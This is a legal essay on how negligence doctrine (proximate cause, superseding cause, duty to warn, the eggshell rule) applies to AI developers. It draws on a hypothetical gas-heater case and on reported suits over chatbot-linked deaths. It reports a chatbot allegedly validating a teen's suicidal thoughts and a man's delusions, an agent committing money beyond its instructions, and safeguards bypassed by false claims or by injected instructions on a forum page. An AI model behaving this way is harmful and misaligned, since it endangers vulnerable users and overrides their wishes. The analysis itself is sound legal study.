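3. A household assistant omitted its usual safety warning about gas because the question mixed two languages, and someone who followed the advice suffered carbon monoxide poisoning.
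4. After receiving this message, with these misspellings and these forty lines of log, the assistant told this man how to override this heater's safety cut-out, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

Section 29 will usually support the version about dangerous gas advice. A reasonable developer would check its model's advice about gas because bad advice could poison people, which is what happened here. If the man's only proof of carelessness is that the developer never tested mixed-language questions, the version that mentions those questions fits better. He would still win, because the tests were necessary precisely because the model might behave less safely in such conversations.

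Nobody could have written the most detailed version before the accident, so no developer could have taken precautions against it. The version in which an AI model gives a bad answer is too broad. A developer couldn't work out from it what to test or check, so it cannot explain why this developer was careless. It would also cover injuries that have nothing to do with the danger of gas. Suppose the man had followed the same instructions but dropped the heater's steel front panel on his foot before any gas escaped. He would have been hurt while following a bad answer, but he could have broken his foot in the same way while following correct instructions for cleaning the heater. Under § 29, he should lose that claim for the same reason as the child with the shotgun.

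The man therefore has to consider proximate cause when he decides what carelessness to allege. If he alleges that the developer should never have released a general-purpose model, a very wide range of injuries would fall within the risk, but few juries would find the release careless. If he alleges that the developer skipped a cheap set of tests on gas advice, he is much more likely to prove breach, but he can recover only for harm from the dangers those tests were meant to reveal. The developer has to describe the risk the same way for both breach and proximate cause. It cannot argue that it took enough care over gas advice in general and then, once the jury has disagreed, argue that the real risk was a message in Portuguese and English.

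Applying Section 29 still requires judgement. Its drafters acknowledged that some accidents have more than one plausible description, that the choice between them can be somewhat arbitrary, and that juries should make it using common sense. But the section excludes descriptions unconnected to what made the defendant's conduct careless, which rules out the broadest and narrowest descriptions of the harm in the heater case.

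### Treating AI failures as a class

Several scholars argue that courts should judge whether an AI failure was foreseeable by its type, even when nobody could have predicted the individual case. Much of the argument rests on established law. In *Hughes*, Lord Morris quoted a 1935 judgment that found it enough for an accident to be "of a class that might well be anticipated" from the careless act. A claimant suing an AI developer can rely on that sentence without asking for a special rule.

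The argument also depends on what developers know. Rane (2026) writes that the creators of AI systems know to expect unexpected behavior from them, while consumers do not. The research on language, long conversations and attacks supports her claim.

A further premise is that this knowledge should count against the developer rather than excuse it. In her 2024 paper, Rane argues that a pattern of erratic behaviour does not excuse a person from acting reasonably, and should not excuse a model or its "human handlers" either. She cites *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which Menlove built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him it was a fire hazard, and he said he would chance it. He couldn't have known when the hay would catch fire, but that didn't justify leaving it there. The comparison is fair only where the developer has had a similarly definite warning, since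 Menlove knew that the danger was fire and which haystack might cause it.

The scholars also need to show that AI failures form classes that a court can use. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, credits the legal scholar Anat Lior with the argument that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even if particular ones are not. This is the weakest premise, because alignment failures range from excessive flattery to sabotage, which require completely different safeguards. "Safety behaviour that weakens when users switch languages" is a much better class, because it is broad enough to include cases nobody has seen and specific enough that an engineer could start testing for it now.

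Finally, the claimant's injury has to be one that the class of failure threatened. According to Abungu, Maarten Herbosch would allow liability if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and thinks negligence law needs only targeted changes to deal with AI. Gabriel Weil accepts that complex alignment failures and malicious misuse make foreseeability very uncertain. He wants judges to take a broad view at the proximate cause stage and hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm.

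A category of harm, such as carbon monoxide poisoning, is different from a class of failure, such as losing safety behaviour in mixed-language messages. *Hughes* is mainly about the harm and the known danger that produced it, so the man may not need to prove much about the class of failure at this stage. That proof matters more when he tries to show that the developer was careless. Both the harm and the class of failure matter under § 29, because the harm has to result from the danger the developer should have guarded against.

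### Where the class argument runs out

If the class is "some AI failure causing some harm", the argument makes every injury foreseeable. A model with a billion users will eventually contribute to almost every kind of accident. For example, a user will read an unnecessarily long answer while crossing a road, and a car will hit him. If that is foreseeable because models sometimes give poor answers, the developer is liable for nearly everything that follows from its carelessness, which is close to the rule in *Polemis* that the Privy Council rejected.

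A claimant also chooses the class after seeing the accident. Viscount Simonds warned in *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* that "After the event even a fool is wise", and a lawyer who has the conversation log can always find a class that includes the conversation. One safeguard is to ask whether a careful engineer could have written the description before the accident and used it to choose a precaution. "Dangerous advice about gas appliances" passes this test easily, but "failures involving heater logs and misspelled Portuguese" fails unless someone had already noticed a problem with logs. The test also stops a developer from making a known danger look new by adding details to it.

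Some categories of harm may also be impossible for anyone to describe in advance. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, discuss commentators who feared this about systems whose behaviour emerges from interactions among their parts. The paper argues that ordinary liability rules are badly suited to such cases, and proposes a fund, paid for at least partly by the AI industry, to compensate people whose claims would otherwise fail. It was written before ChatGPT existed, and researchers have since described many of the failures that might once have seemed impossible to foresee. The proposal still makes sense for the first victim of a kind of harm that nobody could have described. Calling that person's injury foreseeable would stretch the concept of negligence, and a fund could pay without pretending that the developer should have known.

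Yao accepts that a general description may help show that a developer owed some duty of care, but points out that it also fails to settle how to allocate fault when several parties could have prevented the harm. Both the model's developer and the appliance firm could foresee dangerous advice about gas, so its foreseeability gives a jury no reason to make the developer pay 80% of the damages rather than 20%.

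Yao suggests using the record of the interaction to find where an AI system departed from what the user had authorised. In one of his examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship, which his instructions didn't cover. The method is less useful in the heater case, where the assistant did answer the question but the answer was dangerous.

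Yao's objection is sound, but it does not show that a court should reject the broad description when deciding proximate cause. At that stage, the court decides whether each defendant can be liable for the injury. More detail becomes useful afterwards, when the court can divide the damages by comparing what each defendant did wrong. The developer was better placed to discover that its model behaved less safely in mixed-language conversations, since it could test for this on behalf of all its customers. The appliance firm knew which heaters it sold and could have blocked questions about overriding their cut-outs.

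### Two deaths after the same conversations

On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours over several months talking to ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Their estates sued OpenAI separately. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), his mother's case in California state court is mainly about whether ChatGPT contributed to her killing, while his estate's federal case is mainly about his suicide. The complaints allege that the chatbot reinforced his belief that people around him were spying on him and trying to kill him.

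In *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suicide case because it was so similar to the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. As quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the risk the defendants knew or should have known about, which "may not be the same risk" for Soelberg's violence towards himself as for his violence towards his mother. He also thought that whether GPT-4o caused the suicide by encouraging delusions and self-harm was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his mother's death by encouraging delusions and harm to others.

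The judge was deciding whether two lawsuits could go ahead at once, so he did not rule that either death was foreseeable or that the two risks were different. Still, his reasoning makes it harder to describe the danger simply as "a chatbot harming a vulnerable user". Both lawsuits involved the same man's conversations with the same model, yet the judge thought that a finding about one death might not settle the other. The Privy Council similarly required the claimant to show that each kind of damage, from the oil on the slipways and from the fire, was foreseeable.

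The estates could answer that both deaths came from a single danger, a chatbot agreeing with a paranoid man that the people around him wanted to kill him. Under § 29, the strength of that answer depends on what they can prove OpenAI did wrong. If OpenAI carelessly released a model that confirmed users' delusions about people they knew, an attack on one of those people is among the most obvious dangers, and a jury could reasonably put suicide within the same risk. If the only carelessness they can prove is that the model responded badly to users who talked about suicide, Soelberg's death fits the risk much better than his mother's. Her estate would then need evidence that OpenAI knew or should have known about violence towards others, and warnings about suicide alone might not be enough.

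## When a user's or attacker's own act relieves the developer

In the heater case, the man overrode the safety cut-out himself. The developer can argue that the man's decision, rather than the assistant's answer, caused the poisoning. The argument would be stronger if he had lied to the assistant to get the instructions, or if a stranger had planted them on a web page that the assistant read.

A superseding cause is a later act or event that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. American courts used to find one readily when the later act was deliberate. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railway's tank car derailed and leaked petrol, and a man struck a match nearby, causing an explosion. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he had been lighting a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

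Section 34 of the third Restatement of Torts drops that distinction and applies the test from § 29. Even when somebody else's act helped cause the harm, the defendant is liable if the harm came from a risk that made its own conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room is still liable if the stranger chooses to attack the guest, because hotels guard their keys to prevent crime.

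The California Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers chased him at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The court upheld a verdict against the station because it could have foreseen that its contest would make young listeners drive recklessly.

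### Dividing the damages

Comparative fault lets a jury divide responsibility by percentage. Suppose the man's losses come to $1 million, and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the appliance firm and 20% to him, for ignoring a warning label on the heater. He recovers $800,000. Some states let him collect all $800,000 from the developer, which must then pursue the appliance firm for its share. Others let him collect only $500,000 from the developer.

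In California, he would recover some damages even if the jury found him 90% at fault. In Florida, since 2023, he would ordinarily recover nothing in negligence if he were more than half at fault. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, still reject a negligence claim if the claimant's own carelessness contributed at all to the harm.

Courts have less need for the doctrine of superseding cause when they can divide the damages. In *Barry v. Quality Steel Products* (2003), two carpenters fell when the brackets supporting their roof platform failed, and the brackets' makers blamed the carpenters' employer. Connecticut's supreme court decided that juries should no longer treat a later careless act as a superseding cause, because juries could assign each defendant its share of the blame. The court kept the doctrine for unforeseeable deliberate wrongs, crimes and natural forces.

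*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a jury may divide the blame between a user and the maker of an automated system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had also been overriding the car's automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for and done more to keep drivers' attention on the road.

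On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla's design and warnings defective. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and set compensation at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which McGee's share of the fault did not reduce, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

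The verdict, in a product liability case, doesn't bind other courts. But the jury put most of the blame on the driver and still made the maker pay, because inattention is a danger a driver-assistance system should guard against. The man in the heater case is in a better position than McGee, since a household assistant's developer expects people to follow its instructions.

### Breaking the terms of use

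A use can still be foreseeable when the developer's terms of use forbid it. The ban may help the claimant, because companies seldom forbid something they have never imagined. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI relies on terms that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Those terms are also evidence that OpenAI knew some users might use it that way.

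A claimant can strengthen that evidence with the developer's enforcement records. If the developer of the heater assistant had banned "advice on modifying gas appliances" but its logs showed thousands of such questions a month, it could hardly say it expected people to obey. A general ban on unlawful or dangerous uses would prove much less, and would not show, for instance, that the developer had foreseen the home-made insulin pump.

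The terms can still reduce the damages. A jury may blame an adult who read a clear warning beside the chat box and ignored it, but it is less likely to blame someone who clicked "accept" on thousands of words two years earlier. The terms do little to protect the developer from a claim by a neighbour who breathed the gas and never agreed to them.

### Getting round the safeguards

After years of published attacks, a developer can't credibly claim that an attempt to defeat its safeguards was unforeseeable. It is more useful to ask how much effort the user needed. The maker of a child-resistant bottle should expect some children to twist off the cap, but it need not design the bottle to withstand an adult with a hacksaw.

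Suppose the assistant refused to explain the override until the man falsely said he was a heating engineer. If the developer's testers had recorded that this one sentence usually worked, the man's lie was foreseeable and the safeguard was weak. The developer could reasonably argue that it didn't breach its duty, because real engineers need such instructions and it can't check everyone's qualifications. But it would be conceding that some people will lie, so it would have to show that the benefit to engineers justified the danger to everyone else.

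The developer's position would be much better if specialists had spent weeks inventing a technique that no earlier research suggested, or if thieves had stolen the model's parameters and retrained it to ignore its safeguards. It would be worse if the false excuse had come from the model. A court should also check that the user was trying to get around the safeguards. People reword questions when they didn't understand the first answer, and the man was not garbling his Portuguese to disguise his request.

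A user's deception counts most heavily against the user. If the man lied and then poisoned himself, a jury could assign him a large share of the fault. If he poisoned his upstairs neighbour instead, the jury could blame him as well as the developer, but the neighbour would still not be at fault.

### Instructions planted by an outsider

The man might also have asked the assistant to summarise a forum thread about his heater. A stranger had hidden a line in the thread telling AI systems to describe the cut-out as faulty and safe to bypass. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it works because AI systems can't reliably separate instructions from other text. The man did nothing wrong, and the stranger probably committed a crime.

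Kai Greshake and colleagues publicly demonstrated such attacks in February 2023. In 2025 Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could let an attacker extract a company's data by sending a single email, without anyone clicking on it. A developer that lets its model read web pages or emails today therefore knows that some of them will contain hostile instructions. The developer would have a better defence if the attacker had broken into the appliance firm's servers and rewritten the assistant's own instructions, because guarding those servers was the firm's job.

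A developer that took reasonable care against a foreseeable crime is not liable for it. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a woman had died from a Tylenol capsule that somebody had laced with cyanide. The maker knew of the danger because poisoned Tylenol had killed seven people around Chicago in 1982, but it had since added seals that exceeded federal requirements. A federal court in New York ruled for the company without a trial. A developer could make a similar argument if it had separated trusted instructions from web text as well as current methods allowed and had run an independent check on advice about gas. Without that check, it could not convincingly blame the stranger's crime, because the same check would have caught the model's own mistakes.

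### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Suicide is the hardest of these acts to classify legally, because the person who acts is also the victim. American courts traditionally treated it as a superseding cause, with exceptions for defendants such as hospitals and jailers, who must guard against it, and for those whose wrongdoing caused the state of mind that led to it. Under Section 34, the result would depend on whether the danger of suicide was one of the reasons the defendant should have taken more care.

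Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed in San Francisco by his family's law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that within months ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, and that he told it he found the thought of suicide calming. According to the complaint, the chatbot validated these thoughts, drew him away from his family, discussed methods with him and offered to draft a suicide note. He died on 11 April 2025.

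His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They claim negligence and strict product liability, each for defective design and failure to warn, along with wrongful death and unfair business practices. In the complaint, they call his death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of features such as persistent memory and a tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

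The complaint also describes two changes to OpenAI's rules. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024, five days before launching the GPT-4o model, OpenAI allegedly told it to keep such conversations going without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, according to the complaint, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. The family says Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

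In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that Adam had told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's safety filters. The family disputes this account.

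These arguments belong to different parts of the claim. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts bear on factual cause, meaning whether he would have died anyway, and on how the law treats fragile victims. His disguising of questions as fiction bears on foreseeability. If he had disguised every question, OpenAI could say that the danger was hidden. But the complaint quotes messages in which he allegedly described his intentions openly, and if a jury accepts them, occasional disguises elsewhere would matter much less.

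The 100 referrals are evidence that OpenAI took precautions, but they also suggest that its system detected signs of danger more than 100 times and kept responding. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If the family proves this and the rule changes, OpenAI will struggle to call suicide an unforeseeable use, because it had written instructions for that situation.

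OpenAI has a better argument from *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which California's supreme court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to professional help. A chatbot's developer could say that it is even less like a therapist than a pastor is. But the Raines accuse OpenAI of encouraging their son, as well as failing to rescue him, and *Nally* gives much less protection against a claim of encouragement.

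An English court might divide the loss. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner killed himself in a cell after the police, who knew he was a suicide risk, left a hatch in the door open. The House of Lords held that his act could not relieve the police of liability, since they had a duty to prevent it. But the court halved the damages to reflect his responsibility. A California jury could also assign part of the fault to Adam, though it would judge him by what could be expected of someone his age.

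No jury has yet considered these points. On 3 February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others to be managed together and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the move, and Adam's father opposed it. By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

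### The Florida State University shooting

When a user attacks someone else, the victim is not at fault, but the developer can blame the attacker. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360. A survivor had filed a separate federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

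Whether OpenAI could have known of the danger depends largely on what the gunman typed. A few questions about guns or campuses would give little warning, because thousands of hunters, students and novelists ask them innocently. The warning would be much stronger if he said he wanted to kill people and then asked about a particular place and time. If reasonable automatic monitoring would have picked out the messages, OpenAI had constructive knowledge of the danger, even if no employee read them.

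In her reply, the widow told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment's protection of free speech to defend its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the court disagrees, OpenAI could win on that defence even if the shooting was foreseeable.

Courts have ruled both ways on whether free speech protects defendants from such claims. In *Weirum*, the court held that the First Amendment did not protect the radio station, because the claim concerned the foreseeable results of a broadcast that had put lives at risk. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a claim that an Ozzy Osbourne song had led a 19-year-old to kill himself, partly on free-speech grounds and partly because his suicide was not a foreseeable result of recorded music. A chatbot's reply is easier to distinguish from a song, because it responds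 to one person and to what that person has just revealed.

If the widow reaches a jury, OpenAI may not be able to pass most of the damages on to the gunman. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a gunman shot a man in a Walmart car park. Florida's supreme court refused to let the businesses that had failed to provide adequate security reduce their share of the damages by blaming the shooter. The legislature changed that rule in 2023 for property owners and operators, but the new law does not mention software companies.

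### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself, according to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had suspended her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of what she wrote, and acknowledges it did not tell the police. It said her conversations did not meet its threshold for doing so, which was evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

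The victims' families allege that OpenAI knew much more. Edelson PC (2026), which also represents them, says that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". A specialist team then allegedly concluded that she posed a credible and specific threat to real people and urged the company to notify the police, but OpenAI's leaders overruled it. The families also allege that she opened a second account and continued the same conversations. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in later suits claim public relations officials were among those who overrode the safety team, and that OpenAI disputes this.

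British Columbia sued OpenAI in September to recover the cost of a replacement school and mental health care. The province says "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

If the families prove their version, OpenAI could not easily call the shooting unforeseeable, because its own staff had foreseen it. The families would still need to show that OpenAI had a duty. People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence unless they helped create the danger or have a special relationship with one of the people involved. The claim that ChatGPT helped the shooter fits the first exception, while the claim that OpenAI should have called the police mostly depends on the second.

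The leading case on that second exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did. California's supreme court held that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that now impose a duty to warn or protect, and 17 more that permit therapists to disclose such threats.

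Lior argues for a similar but narrow duty on AI companies. Chatbot companies have weaker duties of confidentiality than therapists, who must break a strict promise to warn anyone. She would limit the duty to conversations flagged by automated systems, so companies need not read everything. She also suggests extending it to self-harm, perhaps by asking users to name an emergency contact. Her example is a suit against Google over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas. Google's systems allegedly flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it.

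She recognises that violence is difficult to predict, even for therapists, and that false alarms would be common. The number of users makes this much worse. Suppose a chatbot has 700 million users, and one in 10 million of them is planning a shooting. A system that catches 90% of those 70 people and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others would report 63 real threats and about 70,000 false ones. Sending every flag to the police would overwhelm them and expose many innocent people to investigation. This objection is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, where human reviewers had allegedly singled out this user.

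The lack of a named target is a more serious obstacle. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill some child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. California's supreme court held that the county had no duty to warn the local police or parents, since he had not identified a victim. OpenAI can rely on this decision unless the shooter's messages pointed to her school or particular people. A California stalking case would easily meet the requirement of an identified victim. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked after his former girlfriend sued. From then on, the company knew who might attack her.

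The families must also prove that a call to the police would have made a difference. In *Tarasoff*, the therapists notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Eight months passed between OpenAI's suspension of the account and the shooting, so the Canadian police might have had time to intervene, or might have found no grounds to. The alleged second account could help the families, because if OpenAI had recognised it, the company would have had a later and more urgent reason to call.

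Lior warns that too broad a duty could encourage companies to stop monitoring, since they can't report what they don't see. She expects courts to reject this wilful blindness now that the danger is well known. A company that stopped monitoring would also lose evidence it might need in its own defence, as would a developer that cut back on testing.

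## Fragile victims and odd prompts

Under the eggshell-plaintiff rule, a wrongdoer is liable for the whole injury, even if the victim's unusual fragility made it far worse than anyone would have expected. Several of the people in these lawsuits had apparently been unwell before they began confiding in a chatbot. The rule often defeats a developer's likely argument that a healthy user would not have been harmed.

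Suppose the man in the heater case had a diseased heart. The gas would have given a healthy person a headache, but it gives him a heart attack and he never works again. If the developer was careless, it must pay for the heart attack, even though it could not have known about his heart.

### What the rule covers

American law students usually learn the rule from a case about two schoolboys in Waukesha, Wisconsin. George Putney, aged 11, reached his foot across the classroom aisle and kicked Andrew Vosburg, aged 14, just below the knee. The kick was very slight, according to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Vosburg v. Putney*. But Vosburg had hurt the same leg a few weeks earlier, and Putney's lawyers said the older wound had already diseased the bone. They wanted the jury to limit the damages to what Putney might have expected from such a kick. The Wisconsin Supreme Court refused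 in *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), holding that a wrongdoer is liable for all injuries resulting directly from the wrongful act, whether or not he could have foreseen them.

The court still ordered a new trial, because a doctor had told the jury what caused the injury without taking the earlier wound into account. It held that the kick was wrongful because the teacher had already called the class to order, and said it would have hesitated to hold Putney liable for the same kick during a playground game. Vosburg's leg would have been just as fragile on the playground, so its fragility did not make the kick wrongful, though it did increase the damages.

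The leading English case is *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962). Smith's job included lowering metal articles into a tank of molten material. Some of it splashed out and burned his lip, where the tissue was already pre-malignant. The burn set off a cancer that killed him. *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* had recently limited liability to foreseeable kinds of damage, and few people would foresee cancer from a burnt lip. Lord Parker held that it was enough that the employers could foresee the burn. How much damage followed depended on the "characteristics and constitution of the victim". Tay (1963), in *Foreseeability and the “Egg-Shell Skull” Cases*, supported this reading but noted that other scholars thought the egg-shell skull rule conflicted with *The Wagon Mound*.

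Section 31 of the third Restatement of Torts states the American rule more broadly. Someone whose wrongful conduct harms a person is liable for all the harm, even if that person's existing physical or mental condition, or some other characteristic, made it greater or of a different type than one would reasonably expect. The equivalent section of the second Restatement mentioned only physical conditions. Iowa's supreme court applied that older version in *Benn v. Thomas* (1994), where a man with heart disease had died of a heart attack six days after a road accident. The court explained that once a defendant has caused some injury, the rule removes the usual foreseeability limit on liability (extract in *Proximate Cause*, teaching materials hosted by Harvard). According to *The eggshell plaintiff* (George, 2016), California applies the rule to strict liability as well as negligence, so it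 would also help a claimant who sued over a defective product.

The usual justification, which appears in the Minnesota case *Rowe v. Munye*, is that a careless person should bear the loss rather than an innocent one. Under the same rule, a developer that carelessly injures an unusually tough person pays only for that person's small injury, even if an average person would have been hurt more.

This helps the man with the diseased heart only if he first proves that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure poisoned him.

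### When the illness would have done the harm anyway

The developer pays only for the harm it added to the man's existing illness. If his heart would have forced him to retire in five years anyway, the developer owes him five years' lost earnings.

It is often hard to separate the harm an accident causes from the harm caused by a victim's earlier conditions. In *Harris v. ShopKo* (Utah Supreme Court, 2013), a display chair collapsed under a customer, Wendy Harris, and she still had back pain three years later. Her medical history included three car accidents and treatment for neck, back and leg pain. She asked for about $73,000 in medical expenses. The jury found the shop negligent but awarded her only $25,000 of that, after the judge told it to separate the two kinds of harm.

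A lower appeal court thought this instruction was wrong because those conditions caused no symptoms on the day she fell. The supreme court disagreed, since a dormant condition can still contribute to later pain. But it put the burden of proof on the defendant, who pays for everything if the jury cannot separate the two causes. The shop had given the jury no sound basis for dividing the harm, so Harris got a new trial.

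States differ on who must prove the division. A model jury instruction from the New Jersey Courts notes that the burden moves to defendants that have vastly greater access to the crucial evidence. A claimant could argue that this describes an AI developer, which holds the records of how its model behaved. The argument is only partly convincing, because the claimant's side has the medical records and the family's memories of the illness.

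English courts may also reduce damages to reflect the chance that the claimant would have fallen ill anyway. Suppose a developer's carelessness causes a chatbot to worsen a user's manic episode, and the user loses £500,000 as a result. If there was a 40% chance that he would soon have had an equally damaging episode for some other reason, a court might award him £300,000.

### Fragile minds

Courts have been slower to protect mentally fragile people than physically fragile ones. They fear a large number of claims, some fraudulent, and damages out of proportion to a moment's carelessness.

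In *Page v Smith* (House of Lords, 1995), a driver cut across Mr Page's path and their cars collided. Nobody was physically hurt. Page had suffered from chronic fatigue syndrome for years but was recovering. He said the accident had made the condition permanent, and the trial judge awarded him £162,153. By three votes to two, the Lords held that he only had to show that the driver could have foreseen some personal injury to him, whether physical or psychiatric. A collision at about 30 miles an hour could obviously have injured him physically, so it did not matter that a tougher person would have suffered no psychiatric harm. The Lords sent the case back to the Court of Appeal to decide whether the accident had caused his illness.

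The two dissenting judges would have asked whether the driver could have foreseen psychiatric illness in a person of "normal fortitude". Lord Jauncey imagined a motorist who gently bumps a parked car with its hysteria-prone owner inside. He thought common sense was strongly against compensating the owner. Tan (1995), in *Nervous Shock to Primary Victims*, sided with the dissenters, partly because shock travels through the eye and ear and so can affect far more people than a physical impact. That concern is greater for a product that hundreds of millions of people talk to.

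Later decisions limited *Page*. In 2007 the Lords rejected a claim by Mr Grieves, who had become mentally ill from worrying that his exposure to asbestos would make him physically ill. According to Thompsons' *House of Lords rejects pleural plaques claim*, the disease that the defendant could have foreseen had not occurred, and the risk of it would not have made a person of reasonable fortitude mentally ill. People who suffer because they saw someone else hurt must meet further conditions, including a close tie of love and affection with the victim. In *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (UK Supreme Court, January 2024), nobody disputed that such claimants need a medically recognisable psychiatric illness, so ordinary grief is not enough.

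*Page* is therefore an awkward precedent for a user whose delusions deepened over months of conversation, because he was never in anything like a collision. The English cases on stress at work are closer, because they also involve harm that builds up slowly while two parties deal with each other regularly. *Sutherland v Hatton* (England and Wales Court of Appeal, 2002) is the leading case. An employer can usually assume that an employee can withstand the normal pressures of the job unless it knows of "some particular problem or vulnerability", according to CMS's *Important case for Employers involved in Workplace Stress Related Claims*. Knowledge includes what the employer ought to have known. Mental illness may also be easier to foresee in a known individual than in the general population, according to one of the court's propositions listed in the Society of Radiographers' *Resource Handout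 for Hub Health and Safety Managing stress in the workplace*.

On that approach, a developer could assume that a new user is ordinarily resilient. That assumption would be harder to defend if the user had told the chatbot that he had bipolar disorder, had stopped taking his medication and had not slept for four days.

American courts often apply the eggshell rule to mental illness once the claimant has proved an ordinary wrong. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970), a 14-year-old girl developed schizophrenia after a car crash that injured nobody physically. A federal appeals court applying New York law ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether the crash had triggered an illness to which she was already prone. If it had, the damages could still reflect the likelihood that she would have developed it anyway. Pospis Law's *The “Egg Shell Skull Rule” in New York Tort Law* (2026) reports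 that New York still applies the rule to dormant psychological conditions.

American judges are stricter when distress is the only injury. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), California's supreme court allowed a claim for serious distress but measured seriousness by whether a reasonable, "normally constituted" person could cope with the situation. Suicide and physical injuries from a suicide attempt are bodily harm, so this restriction matters most to users who suffered only delusions or despair. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty of care to cover emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. A chatbot that tormented a user for weeks would clearly qualify, but one that politely agreed with his delusions would be a much harder case, because a person who did the same might be doing nothing legally wrong.

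### Vulnerable users as a foreseeable group

In most eggshell cases the defendant does something that would have been careless towards anybody, and the victim turns out to be fragile. Harm from a chatbot may not fit that pattern, because a tendency to flatter users and agree with them may do most people no harm worth suing over but endanger someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him. The eggshell rule can't help him unless he shows that the developer was careless, and he can't show that by pointing to the effect on ordinary users. He has to argue that a careful developer would have expected users like him.

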